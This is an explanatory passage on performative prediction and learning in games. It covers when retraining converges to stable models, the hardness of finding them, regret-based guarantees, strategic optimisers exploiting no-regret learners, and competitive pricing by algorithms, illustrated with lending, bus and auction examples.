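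An honest bank uses one model both to predict and to steer, so it has to accept some prediction error in order to steer. Deception removes this trade-off. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, a deployer can always gain from deception if the honest optimum is not stable, so the incentive to deceive comes from the gap between stable and optimal models.

Fear of getting caught might restrain the bank. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues model this fear as a penalty that grows with the distance between the two models, and conclude that such a self-imposed penalty is not enough to protect users. The lending example is consistent with this. If the bank adds the squared distance between the models to its loss, it publishes a figure of about 79% for the first group, privately predicts 73%, and sees 67% repay. The gap is smaller, but the published model still steers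 applicants further than the honest optimum did. They argue for regulation instead, since people who need a loan or a job often can't walk away.

### Changing the loss, the models or the goal

One reply is that the loss should include people's welfare, because the optimum is only as good as the loss. Perdomo notes that a loss can reward good outcomes directly instead of accurate forecasts. If 80% of the bank's applicants are in the second group, and each default adds 1 to the loss, the optimal θ falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and repayment in that group rises from 35% to almost 39%. But the bank now tells these applicants that they have a 45% chance of repaying, which is less accurate than before.

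Changing preferences also make it unclear how to measure welfare. The three rows of scores for the simulated recommender use three possible standards, and no experiment can settle which is right. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways of defining what an AI system should aim for when it can influence what people want. Each either permitted influence that people might object to or was so cautious that it ruled out useful behaviour. Learning the standard from human feedback doesn't avoid this difficulty because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, a system can also do well by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

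Another reply is to restrict the models that a deployer may use. A rule that predictions must be calibrated on the data they produce would leave the bank with only the stable model. In other cases, the rule would allow more than one model. Suppose a bank fails with probability 5% if the public forecast of failure is below 50%, and with probability 95% otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are both accurate and have the same squared loss, but depositors have good reason to prefer the first. A forecaster could therefore require calibration first, then choose among the calibrated forecasts based on welfare.

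Restrictions on influence are harder to design. Penalising changes in people's preferences also discourages changes they would welcome, such as those that follow from a good argument. Krueger and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive to influence people without adding an incentive to keep them as they are. They tried this by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. The method worked in their simple tests but failed in the simulated news service.

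A deployer could also aim for stability instead of optimality, mainly because stability is easy to check. The bank just refits its model to its current data and sees whether the new model does better. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, checking optimality means comparing all possible models, each on the data it would produce, and current data generally don't contain that information. In the lending example, the stable model's predictions are also honest, and it pushes the two groups apart less than the optimal model does.

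But a stable model still influences people. The bank's stable model lowers repayment in the second group to 36.7%, from the 40% it would be if the bank predicted 50% for everyone. Preferring stable models would leave the bus company with no buses, since it would never learn from its own data how many people would ride them.

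## What retraining reaches and what finding the optimum costs

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. The bank in the lending example would refit its model to the repayments that followed the last deployment, deploy the result and repeat. If it starts by predicting 50% for everyone (θ = 0), the next three rounds give θ = 0.1, 0.125 and 0.131, approaching the stable model at 0.133. Each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

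Let G(θ) be the model with the lowest loss on the data that θ produces. Retraining repeats the step θ_{t+1} = G(θ_t), and a stable model is a fixed point, where G(θ) = θ. For the bank, G(θ) = 0.1 + 0.25θ.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three quantities are in the right proportion:

- The sensitivity ε again limits how far the data move per unit of change in the model. The movement is measured in earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
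- The smoothness β limits how much the data affect the slope of the loss as a function of θ. Moving a data point by one unit changes that slope by at most β.
- The strong convexity γ, the earlier measure of curvature, is the least amount by which the slope rises for each unit that θ moves.

Take two models θ and θ′ that are a distance d apart. On the data from θ′, the slope of the loss at G(θ′) is zero, because G(θ′) is the minimum. The data from θ differ by at most εd, so on those data the slope at the same point is at most βεd. But the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the minimum for the data from θ can be at most βεd/γ away:

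|G(θ) − G(θ′)| ≤ (εβ/γ) |θ − θ′|

The factor is ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, so there is only one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Cutting the distance to it by a factor of 1,000 takes about 10 rounds if ρ is 0.5 and about 690 if ρ is 0.99. For the bank, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, which is 0.25.

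Convergence does not guarantee a good outcome. The bus company has ρ = 0.75, and its retraining converges to running no buses.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ produces y = 0.01θ. Because the loss is linear in θ, it is minimised at θ = −1 for any positive y, however small, and at θ = 1 for any negative y. Retraining therefore alternates between −1 and 1 forever, even though y responds only slightly to θ and θ = 0 is stable. A designer can add curvature by penalising large parameters, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that a penalty strong enough to force convergence may remove the meaningful stable models.

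### When no single model is stable

If all drivers take road A unless its forecast share is above 50%, the forecaster has no stable model. Starting from 0%, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100% forever. No finite ε describes these drivers, because raising the forecast from 50% to 50.1% moves all of them off road A. Such jumps are common where people act on a cut-off, as when physicians treat only patients above a certain risk.

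If the reaction has no jumps, the loss is convex and the parameters are bounded, a stable model exists, but retraining can miss it. Suppose the share on road A falls two points below 50% for every point the forecast is above 50%, and rises two points above 50% for every point the forecast is below. A forecast of 50% is stable, but a forecaster who starts at 60% and retrains on each observed share goes to 30%, 90%, 0%, 100%, 0% and so on. With one parameter, an easy fix is to move the forecast towards the observed share in ever smaller steps.

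With many parameters, there may be no efficient way to find a single stable model. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding one, even approximately, is PPAD-hard once ρ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution certainly exists but may be very hard to find. The standard example is a huge set of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out. Given a point where a path begins, the task is to find another point where a path begins or ends. Such a point must exist, but following the arrows to reach it could take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is as hard as any problem in PPAD, and researchers think an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

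The proof uses a many-dimensional version of the bus company, with loss ‖x‖²/2 − x·z. The best reply to data z is x = z, so if deploying x produces the data g(x), a stable model is a fixed point of g. Now take any hard fixed-point problem T and let the population respond with

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x)

This g has the same fixed points as T. If λ is small, g(x) is close to x and ρ barely exceeds 1, but the answer then has to be more precise. The problem is hard even with a quadratic loss and a linear reaction. For a tolerance of 0.001, some hard cases have a ρ of only about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that some problems require exponentially many rounds of retraining, whatever a learner does between rounds. These are worst cases, and a particular bank's problem could well be easy.

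### Low external regret makes a mixture stable

The difficulty disappears if the deployer may choose among several models at random. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves that any learner with low external regret produces such a mixture, no matter how people react.

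In each round t, the learner deploys a model θ_t, chosen by a deterministic rule from past data, and observes a data point z_t drawn from D(θ_t). Let R(T) be a bound on its external regret over T rounds, with the observed data held fixed. The mixture picks one of θ_1, …, θ_T with equal probability. The proof compares it with an arbitrary fixed model θ′:

1. On the mixture's own data, its expected loss exceeds that of θ′ by the average, over all rounds, of E[ℓ(z; θ_t) − ℓ(z; θ′)], where z comes from D(θ_t).
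2. Replace each expectation with the difference on the observed point, ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − ℓ(z_t; θ′). The learner chose θ_t before z_t was drawn, so the error in each round is zero on average, whatever happened earlier.
3. The average of the observed differences is at most R(T)/T, by the definition of external regret.

No fixed model therefore beats the mixture by more than R(T)/T on the mixture's data, on average over the samples. A high-probability version adds a term that shrinks like 1/√T. The proof uses no property of D, but it needs a regret bound that holds even when the loss function at step t depends on θ_t, because z_t depends on the model just deployed.

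A company that retrains on all its past data, instead of only the latest batch, qualifies as such a learner. This method is follow the leader, which earned nothing on Hartline's two-action sequence. It does much better when the loss is strongly convex, because each new data point moves the best overall model less than the one before, so R(T) grows only like log T. Gradient descent achieves the same rate for strongly convex losses, and √T for losses that are only convex.

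On the road with the 50% cut-off, retraining on all past data gives forecasts of 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60%, 50%, 57% and so on. After the first two, the forecasts alternate between 50%, which sends everyone to road A, and a slightly higher value, which sends everyone away. Road A is full half the time and empty half the time, so the best single forecast for these data is 50%, and the mixture of these forecasts does almost as well. The mixture is nearly stable, although no single forecast in it is. Retraining on only the latest batch gives forecasts that are wrong by 100 percentage points every round, a squared loss of 1. A constant 50% forecast would have lost 0.25 per round on the same data, so external regret grows by 0.75 per round and the theorem provides no guarantee.

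The theorem applies only if people react to the model that was drawn, rather than to the mixture as a whole, and if low external regret is achievable for the loss, which usually means the loss must be convex. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to them.

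That paper's method also reduces the number of models a company has to deploy. For a convex loss with *d* parameters, gradient descent needs on the order of 1/*a*² deployments to get within *a* of stability, while the newer method needs about *d* log(1/*a*). Each deployment reveals the slope of the loss on the data that the model produces, which lets the method discard part of the remaining parameter space. A final calculation assigns weights to the deployed models. With 20 parameters and *a* = 0.01, the method needs roughly 90 deployments instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For strongly convex losses, gradient descent needs only about 100, so the newer method saves little at this precision. If ρ is at most 1, the company doesn't have to randomise, because averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

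### What external regret leaves out

The reduction turns a bound on external regret into a guarantee of stability, but not of optimality, because external regret and stability are both defined with the data held fixed. A bus company that runs no buses has zero external regret and a stable model. A company that runs a full timetable has a risk 0.25 lower, but its external regret is about 0.03 per round because, on its current revenue, it would do slightly better with three quarters of the service.

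The measure that favours the full timetable is performative regret, which Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, define as

Σ [PR(θ_t) − PR(θ_PO)]

averaged over the learner's random choices. Because D has no memory, a company that had deployed θ_PO throughout would have had the risk PR(θ_PO) in every round, so performative regret is policy regret with models as actions. Any method that settles on a stable model with a higher risk than the optimum has performative regret that grows in proportion to T. For the company with no buses, it grows by 0.25 per round.

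### Modelling the response

Minimising the performative risk is harder than retraining because the risk can have several valleys even if the loss has only one. Miller and colleagues give a condition that rules this out: the performative risk is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the reaction satisfies "mixture dominance". Mixture dominance means that data from a model halfway between two others never give a higher average loss than an equal mix of the data from those two. The bank satisfies the condition when its ε is at most 1/2. The bus company's ε of 0.75 lies between the two limits, where retraining converges but the risk may not be convex.

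Miller and colleagues propose that the learner first deploy a variety of models and fit a formula for how the data shift in response, then minimise the risk that the formula predicts. If the bus company tries service levels of 0.2 and 0.6, it observes revenues per unit of service of 0.15 and 0.45. The straight line through these points is z = 0.75θ, which gives a predicted risk of −0.25θ². This risk is lowest at a full timetable, so the company reaches the correct recommendation after two trials.

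The weakness is that the formula may be wrong. Suppose demand stops growing once the service level reaches 0.6, so that revenue per unit never exceeds 0.45. The two trials would give the same results, but a full timetable would have a risk of 0.05, which is worse than running no buses. The best level would be 0.6, with a risk of −0.09.

### Searching with confidence bounds

Jagadeesan and colleagues do not assume a formula, only an upper limit on how strongly the data react. Their method exploits the fact that a deployment reveals more than the deployed model's own loss. The learner can use the new data to calculate the loss of every other model too, and the sensitivity limits how far those figures can be from the truth:

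|PR(θ′) − DPR(θ, θ′)| ≤ L_z ε |θ − θ′|

where L_z again limits how much the loss changes per unit of change in the data. The learner discards any model whose lowest possible risk is above the highest possible risk of the best one, then repeats the search among the rest with a finer grid and more data.

For the buses, L_z is 1 and ε is 0.75. Deploying a full timetable shows that a risk of −0.25 is achievable. Deploying no service gives z = 0, and on these data a service level of θ would have a loss of θ²/2. The change in passengers at that level could reduce the loss by at most 0.75θ, so the level's risk is at least θ²/2 − 0.75θ, which is above −0.25 for every θ below 0.5. These two deployments therefore rule out half the possible timetables. A standard bandit method, which uses only the deployed model's loss, would rule out only levels below about 0.14.

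The method doesn't need the risk to be convex, but it scales badly. Its regret is at most of order

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (L_z ε)^(d/(d+2))

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is a measure of how many near-optimal models there are, and in the worst case it equals the number of parameters. If people don't react, only √T remains. If they do, halving the final model's excess risk takes 8 times as many rounds with one parameter, and 4,096 times as many with ten. The operator also has to supply the limit on ε, and a limit that is too low could discard the optimum. If the reaction is known to be linear, a variant that learns its coefficients brings the regret down to order d√T.

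### Testing nearby models

Du, Xie and Dong (2026), in *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, look for improvements close to the current model. They split the effect of a small change into the change in loss on current data, which the learner can calculate, and the effect of the population's response, which it has to measure. Each iteration works as follows:

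1. Deploy the current model and collect data.
2. For each parameter, deploy a copy with only that parameter shifted slightly, and see how the current model's loss changes on the copy's data.
3. Add this response to the slope on current data, and choose a step that should lower the risk, no longer than a set limit.
4. Deploy the new model. If the risk falls about as much as predicted, keep the model and usually allow longer steps. If not, go back and try a shorter step.

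At a service level of 0.2, the bus company's revenue per unit is 0.15. The slope of the loss on current data is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, which favours cutting service. A trial at 0.3 raises revenue per unit to 0.225. The 0.2 timetable's loss falls from −0.01 to −0.025 when measured on the trial data, a response of −0.15 per unit of service. The total slope is therefore 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, so the company should add buses.

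But the method is guaranteed only to find a point where the slope is close to zero, which may not be a minimum. If the company starts with no buses, both parts of the slope are zero, so it stays at zero buses, the worst possible level.

The table compares roughly what each method requires for ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the trust-region method, the tolerance applies to the slope instead of the risk.

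| Method | Main assumption | Result | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted response (Miller and colleagues) | Correct formula, strongly convex risk | Near-optimal | 100 |
| Confidence bounds (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | Known limit on sensitivity | Near-optimal | Up to 10¹² |
| Trust region (Du and colleagues) | Smooth reaction | Slope near zero | 1,200, with about a million observations each |

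Du and colleagues found in their experiments that the sample requirement was probably too pessimistic. They also compared methods using real credit and income data and simulated reactions. When everyone reacted by the same linear rule, methods that fitted such a rule did best for a given amount of data. When two groups reacted in opposite directions, the trust-region method did best, and the fitted-response method ended further from a zero slope than it had started.

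None of the three methods covers the drivers with a 50% cut-off, because all three work only if the data changes gradually with the model. A company can therefore find a stable mixture without knowing anything about how people react, but it has to assume a good deal to find the optimum.

### Slow reactions

So far, each deployment has produced its full reaction at once. In a model by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, which Farina and Perdomo describe, the population moves only a fraction of the way in each round:

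D_t = (1 − α)D_{t−1} + αD(θ_t)

If α is 0.1 and a round is a week, about half the reaction has appeared after seven weeks and 90% after 22. An experiment that ends too early can give the wrong sign for the slope. One week after the bus company raises service from 0.2 to 0.3, revenue per unit has risen only from 0.15 to 0.1575. The measured response is −0.015 instead of −0.15, so the total slope is +0.035 and the company concludes that it should cut service. As with mini-batching, each trial has to last long enough for the old reaction to fade.

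External regret and stability are still linked, though more weakly, when the data depend on the whole history of models. Farina and Perdomo show that a learner with low external regret then does nearly as well as any fixed model would have done on the data the learner received. But this result applies only to the data already received, and deploying the learner's models again in a random order could produce different data.

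### Drift on top of reaction

In the mixed setting of Lee and Zrnic, where a share w of the data drifts independently of the model, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − w)ρ. Drift can therefore help retraining converge. For example, retraining may fail when ρ = 1.5, but if half the data drift independently, the factor falls to 0.75.

However, the stable model now moves. If it moves by 0.01 per round and the factor is 0.75, the retrained model eventually trails it by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.75) = 0.04. Lee and Zrnic bound the total excess risk over the moving stable model by a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance the stable model travels. Average excess risk therefore approaches zero only if the drift slows.

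Keeping up with a moving optimum is harder. For convex risks, they give a method that tests slightly altered models, with regret of order d√T(1 + P), where P is the total distance the optimum travels. This bound is useful only if P grows more slowly than √T. Under a steady drift of 0.01 per round, which retraining handles with a constant lag, the bound grows faster than T and guarantees nothing useful.

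### Outcomes seen only for accepted cases

A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can make retraining fail even if nobody reacts to the model. Applied to lending, the paper's example assumes that every applicant would repay. Only 10% have a feature X = +1, such as a steady job, and the rest have X = −1. The model's log-odds of repayment are θX, with θ restricted to, say, 0 to 3, and the bank lends to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50%.

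With complete data, the best available model is θ = 0, which predicts 50% for everyone, so everyone gets a loan. But if the bank starts with any positive θ, it lends only to people with X = +1. They all repay, so refitting to their records raises θ to 3. The model then gives these applicants a 95% chance of repaying and everyone else 5%. Further retraining returns the same model, so the model passes the usual stability check even though it rejects 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. Bounds on external regret don't help either, because calculating a model's loss requires the missing outcomes.

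Valdrighi and colleagues suggest keeping the rejected applicants in the training data and assuming the worst about them, within a plausible range for their chance of repaying. For log loss and a linear score, the distance between this update and the one the bank would make with complete data is at most proportional to the product of the share of applicants rejected and the average width of the range. If the bank rejects 30% of applicants and knows their repayment chances to within a range of 20 percentage points, the product is 0.06, compared with 0.3 if it knows nothing about those chances. Records from people whom earlier models accepted can narrow the range if repayment behaviour doesn't change too much from one model to the next. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known.

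## Rivals that exploit a learner's update rule

The borrowers and passengers in the last two sections react to a model, but they don't plan around its next update. A rival who knows the learner's algorithm can, by choosing moves to influence what the learner infers. The bound on external regret still holds against such a rival, but it doesn't limit how much the rival can gain.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) work out that limit in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* for two players who repeat the same game. One player, the learner, uses an algorithm with low external regret, and the other, the optimiser, knows that algorithm and both players' payoffs.

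### The Stackelberg value

The table adds the buyer's payoffs to the earlier example of a seller who sets a price and a buyer who must order before seeing it. Each cell lists the seller's payoff first.

| Price | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.0 |
| Low | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.6 |

As before, the two settle on the high price and the small order, which earns the seller 0.4. Now suppose the seller can commit in advance to charging the high price with probability q. The large order is a best response as long as q is at most 1/2, and the seller then earns 0.8 + 0.2q. The best commitment is q = 1/2, which earns 0.9. This is the seller's Stackelberg value. (By convention, the other player resolves ties in favour of the player who commits.)

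Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any learner with low external regret. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mix of the other actions always does at least as well. The optimiser plays its Stackelberg strategy every round, adjusted slightly so that the intended response is the learner's only best response.

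For example, if the seller charges the high price 40% of the time, a large order earns the buyer 0.04 more on average than a small one, so each small order adds 0.04 to the buyer's expected regret. If the buyer uses exponential weights for a million rounds, its total regret is at most about 1,000, so it places at most about 25,000 small orders. The seller averages at least 0.86 per round, more than twice the 0.4 it would get by using exponential weights itself.

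### Learners that follow running totals

Some learners let an optimiser earn more than its Stackelberg value. A learner is mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of the best action. More precisely, if the total for action i is more than γT below the total for action j, the learner plays i with probability at most γ, where γ tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Exponential weights and the usual versions of EXP3 are mean-based.

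An optimiser who knows the payoffs can calculate a mean-based learner's totals and use them to predict its next move. Deng and colleagues show how to exploit this in a game where the optimiser chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. The optimiser's payoff again comes first, and the 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
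| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser earns most when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Bottom is Middle. Right is at least as good as Middle for the learner only if the optimiser plays Top at least half the time, and the optimiser then earns at most 0 on average from Right. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

It can do much better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The table shows 1,000 rounds against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total.

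| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Final totals (Left, Middle, Right) | Optimiser earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

In the first phase, Left builds up a small lead while Middle falls far behind. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, the learner stays with Left until the lead is gone, then moves to Right. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but its total is still so low that it catches up only in the last round.

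The optimiser averages 0.9 per round. The learner earns a total of 0, and since playing any single action throughout would have earned no more, its external regret is zero. A learner using exponential weights shifts its probabilities gradually, so the optimiser earns less around each switch, but it still averages about 0.87 over a million rounds.

### Swap regret

The learner's mistake shows up if each of its actions is judged separately. Let a_t be the learner's action in round t, and u_t(a) the payoff that action a would have earned in that round. Let φ be a rule that assigns a substitute to each action. Then

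Swap regret = max_φ Σ [u_t(φ(a_t)) − u_t(a_t)]

External regret is measured only against rules that replace every action with the same one. In the game above, the best swap rule keeps Left and replaces Right with Middle. It would have earned the learner 1 instead of 0 in each of the last 450 rounds, so the swap regret is 450.

A learner can keep its swap regret low with a construction by Blum and Mansour, which Hartline explains:

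1. Run one copy of an algorithm with low external regret for each action. The copy for Right, for instance, recommends what to play in place of Right.
2. Choose the probabilities so that they stay the same if the probability of each action is redistributed as its copy recommends.
3. After the round, give each copy the payoffs of all actions, scaled by the probability of the action it is responsible for.

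Because of step 2, the copies' payoffs add up to the learner's own. Each copy does nearly as well on its share of the play as any single substitute would have, so no substitution rule can gain much overall. With k actions, the bound on regret per round is about √k times the bound for external regret.

Against the plan in the table, the copy for Right would have almost no history when the learner first moved to Right. It would soon learn that Middle was earning 1 per round, and the optimiser would lose 2 per round once the learner moved to Middle.

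Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser facing a learner with no swap regret cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. In the rounds where the learner played some action b, the optimiser played its own actions in some mix. Action b must be close to a best response to that mix, because otherwise the learner would have gained a lot by replacing b with another action, and its swap regret would be high. The optimiser therefore did about as well in those rounds as if it had committed to the mix and the learner had responded with b, which by definition earns at most the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to each of the learner's other actions.

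Low external regret is enough for this cap if the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, or if the learner has only two actions, like the buyer above. With two actions, external regret leaves out only the substitution rule that swaps them, and that rule's gain is the sum of the gains from the two constant rules. The seller therefore can't earn more than 0.9 per round from this buyer, even if the buyer is mean-based.

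The cap may not take effect for a long time if the learner is nearly indifferent between actions. Hartline gives a game in which the optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0 and the learner loses only a small amount c by choosing the action the optimiser wants. If the learner's swap regret is r per round, and r is at most c, the optimiser can earn up to r/c. For example, if c is 0.01 and swap regret is 0.005 per round, the optimiser can still earn up to 0.5.

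### Selling to a buyer that learns

Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, found this kind of manipulation in auctions. They cite evidence that most advertisers' bidding on Bing is consistent with low external regret. In their example, a seller offers one buyer an item each round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, the items are worth 600 in total to the buyer, and the seller can earn at most 300 by charging a fixed price.

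The seller can instead accept bids of 0 or 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing. A bid of 1 always wins the item, which is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 afterwards. The buyer runs a separate mean-based learner for each value:

- When the item is worth 1, bidding 1 never loses money, so the buyer always does it.
- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 from each free item and later loses 1/2 on each one it pays for. The total from bidding 1 reaches zero only in the last round, so the buyer keeps overpaying until then.
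- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 per item and then loses 3/4, so it stops after round 800.

The seller collects 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always buys, and another 200 in the remaining 400 rounds, when it buys half the time. This total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price earns. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller can take almost the whole 600 with more bid levels and carefully timed price rises.

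Low swap regret for each value doesn't prevent this. Each of the three learners has only two actions, so low external regret implies low swap regret. Hartline notes that stronger conditions are necessary in games like this one, where a player's payoffs depend on private information. The buyer must also have low regret for not bidding as if its value were lower. When the item was worth 1/2, for instance, the buyer would have earned 50 instead of 0 by copying its bids for a value of 1/4, which stopped after round 800. Braverman and colleagues construct an algorithm with this additional guarantee, and the seller can earn no more against it than by setting the best fixed price.

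A simpler precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth. This rules out the scheme above, but the seller can still earn 350 by lowering the minimum bid over time.

### What the optimiser has to know

The seller can use the same auction to take nearly all the value for any distribution of the buyer's values, so the seller needs to know only that the buyer is mean-based. In other games, the optimiser usually has to know the learner's payoffs, which the learner may be able to conceal.

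*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. It proves that for any method the optimiser might use, some no-regret learner keeps the optimiser below its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. A no-regret learner can still choose badly in a small share of rounds, and these choices can hide its payoffs from the optimiser. The theorem does not show that standard algorithms do this, because the learner in the proof is chosen to defeat the optimiser's method.

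An optimiser that does not know the learner's payoffs can still succeed if it knows the learner's update rule. Zhang and colleagues show this for a learner that uses stochastic mirror ascent, a common family of gradient methods, with known settings. The optimiser first estimates the payoffs from the learner's moves. It then commits to a strategy with enough margin for error that the learner's best response is the intended one even if the estimates are slightly off.

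The search can still take impractically long. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, describe games in which the number of rounds needed to find a nearly optimal commitment against one mean-based learner grows exponentially with the number of actions. To see how this learner responds to a new action, the optimiser has to repeat the action until it outweighs all the earlier rounds. If each trial must last as long as all earlier trials together, 30 trials take more than 500 million rounds.

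Against a learner with no swap regret, the same search takes only polynomially many rounds, because such a learner cannot keep playing an outdated response for long. So although having no swap regret limits the optimiser's gain, in these games it also makes that limit easier to reach. A mean-based learner's slowness protects it less well, because that protection disappears if the optimiser already knows the payoffs.

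### Several learners at once

In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider an online marketplace whose owner faces many sellers, each with its own pricing algorithm. They prove that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if each has no swap regret.

In their example, two learners are each rewarded for matching the optimiser's choice of 0 or 1, while the optimiser is rewarded when the learners disagree with each other. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's construction, so they always have the same probabilities but make independent draws. Their chance of disagreeing is highest, at one half, when those probabilities are 50–50. The optimiser can keep them there by alternating between 0 and 1. If it instead chooses at random each round, chance runs of 0s or 1s shift both learners' probabilities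 in the same direction, and they agree more often. Planning therefore beats every fixed strategy, although the proven advantage is only about 0.00001 per round.

Collina and colleagues also give algorithms that protect the group without shared randomness, but these require all the learners to follow the same protocol, know one another's payoffs and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The paper proves that no efficient method can provide this protection in all games unless PPAD problems, such as finding equilibria, have efficient randomised algorithms.

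Having several learners can also hurt the optimiser. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which two learners earn 1 each if they choose the same option and nothing otherwise. The optimiser earns 1 if they both choose the second option and 0 if they both choose the first. If they both start with the first, their no-regret algorithms can keep them there forever. The optimiser then earns 0, although its Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners settle on the equilibrium it prefers.

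### What the cap leaves out

Capping the rival's gain does not give the learner its best outcome. In the pricing example, the seller can earn about 0.9 per round from any buyer with low external regret, and any mix of outcomes that gives the seller 0.9 leaves the buyer at most 0.3. But suppose the buyer places large orders until the seller first charges the high price, and small orders from then on. If the seller knows this, its best plan is to charge the low price until the last round, which gives the buyer almost 0.6 per round.

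This buyer does better because it gives up the guarantee. If the seller tested the high price once and then charged the low price forever, the buyer would keep placing small orders and lose 0.2 per round. Whether the threat is worth making depends on what the buyer knows about the seller. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) design algorithms for a learner that has a list of possible opponents and a probability for each. They show how to compute the best no-regret algorithm efficiently. The learner may do better without the no-regret requirement, but their method then takes exponential time when both the game and the list are large.

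*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) gives a reason to choose a no-swap-regret algorithm when the learner knows nothing about its opponent. It proves that no other algorithm does at least as well as a no-swap-regret algorithm against every possible optimiser and substantially better against some. Exponential weights lacks this property in some games. But infinitely many other algorithms have it, and in some contract problems both sides earn more if the learner can be manipulated.

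The cap also gives the other player little reason to adopt the same kind of algorithm. If both the seller and the buyer have no swap regret, they settle on high prices and small orders, and the seller could more than double its payoff of 0.4 by committing to a strategy instead. Brown and colleagues prove that in almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium in which neither player randomises), at least one of two no-swap-regret learners would gain by switching to its Stackelberg strategy. Zero-sum games are an important exception.

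People outside the game get no protection, because swap regret counts only the learner's payoffs and the Stackelberg value counts only the optimiser's. If the seller commits to its best strategy, the buyer places large orders, and both earn more than they would with high prices and small orders. But if large orders also send more lorries through a village, neither measure counts the extra traffic.

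## Pricing algorithms and the loss of competitive prices

Low swap regret limits what a rival can gain from a learner, but it does not generally protect people outside the game. Customers of competing sellers are an exception, because prices in a simple market fall to the competitive level if every seller has no swap regret. This guarantee depends on several conditions, and prices can rise far above that level when one fails.

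### Undercutting

Bertrand competition is the standard economic model of sellers who compete on price. In its simplest form, two shops sell the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. In each round, both set a price in whole cents, from 1 cent to 1 euro, the most customers will pay. The cheaper shop makes the sale, or the shops split it evenly if their prices are equal. Someone who owned both shops would charge 1 euro, the monopoly price.

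If both shops charge 1 euro, each earns 50 cents per round. A shop that cut its price to 99 cents would earn 99 cents, so the other would have reason to charge 98, and so on. Once both charge 2 cents, undercutting no longer raises a shop's earnings, because each earns 1 cent and would earn the same by charging 1 cent. Prices of 1 or 2 cents are therefore competitive, and anything higher is supra-competitive.

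Two shops with no swap regret must end up at these prices. Suppose 80 cents is the highest price that either shop still charges regularly. A shop that charges 80 cents makes a sale only when the other charges 80 too, and in those rounds it would have earned almost twice as much by charging 79. If the other shop hardly ever charges 80, the first shop earns almost nothing at that price and would have earned more even at 1 cent. In both cases, some lower price would have earned at least a fixed amount more on average, so a shop with no swap regret can charge 80 cents only in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero. The same argument then applies to 79 cents and each lower price down to 3 cents.

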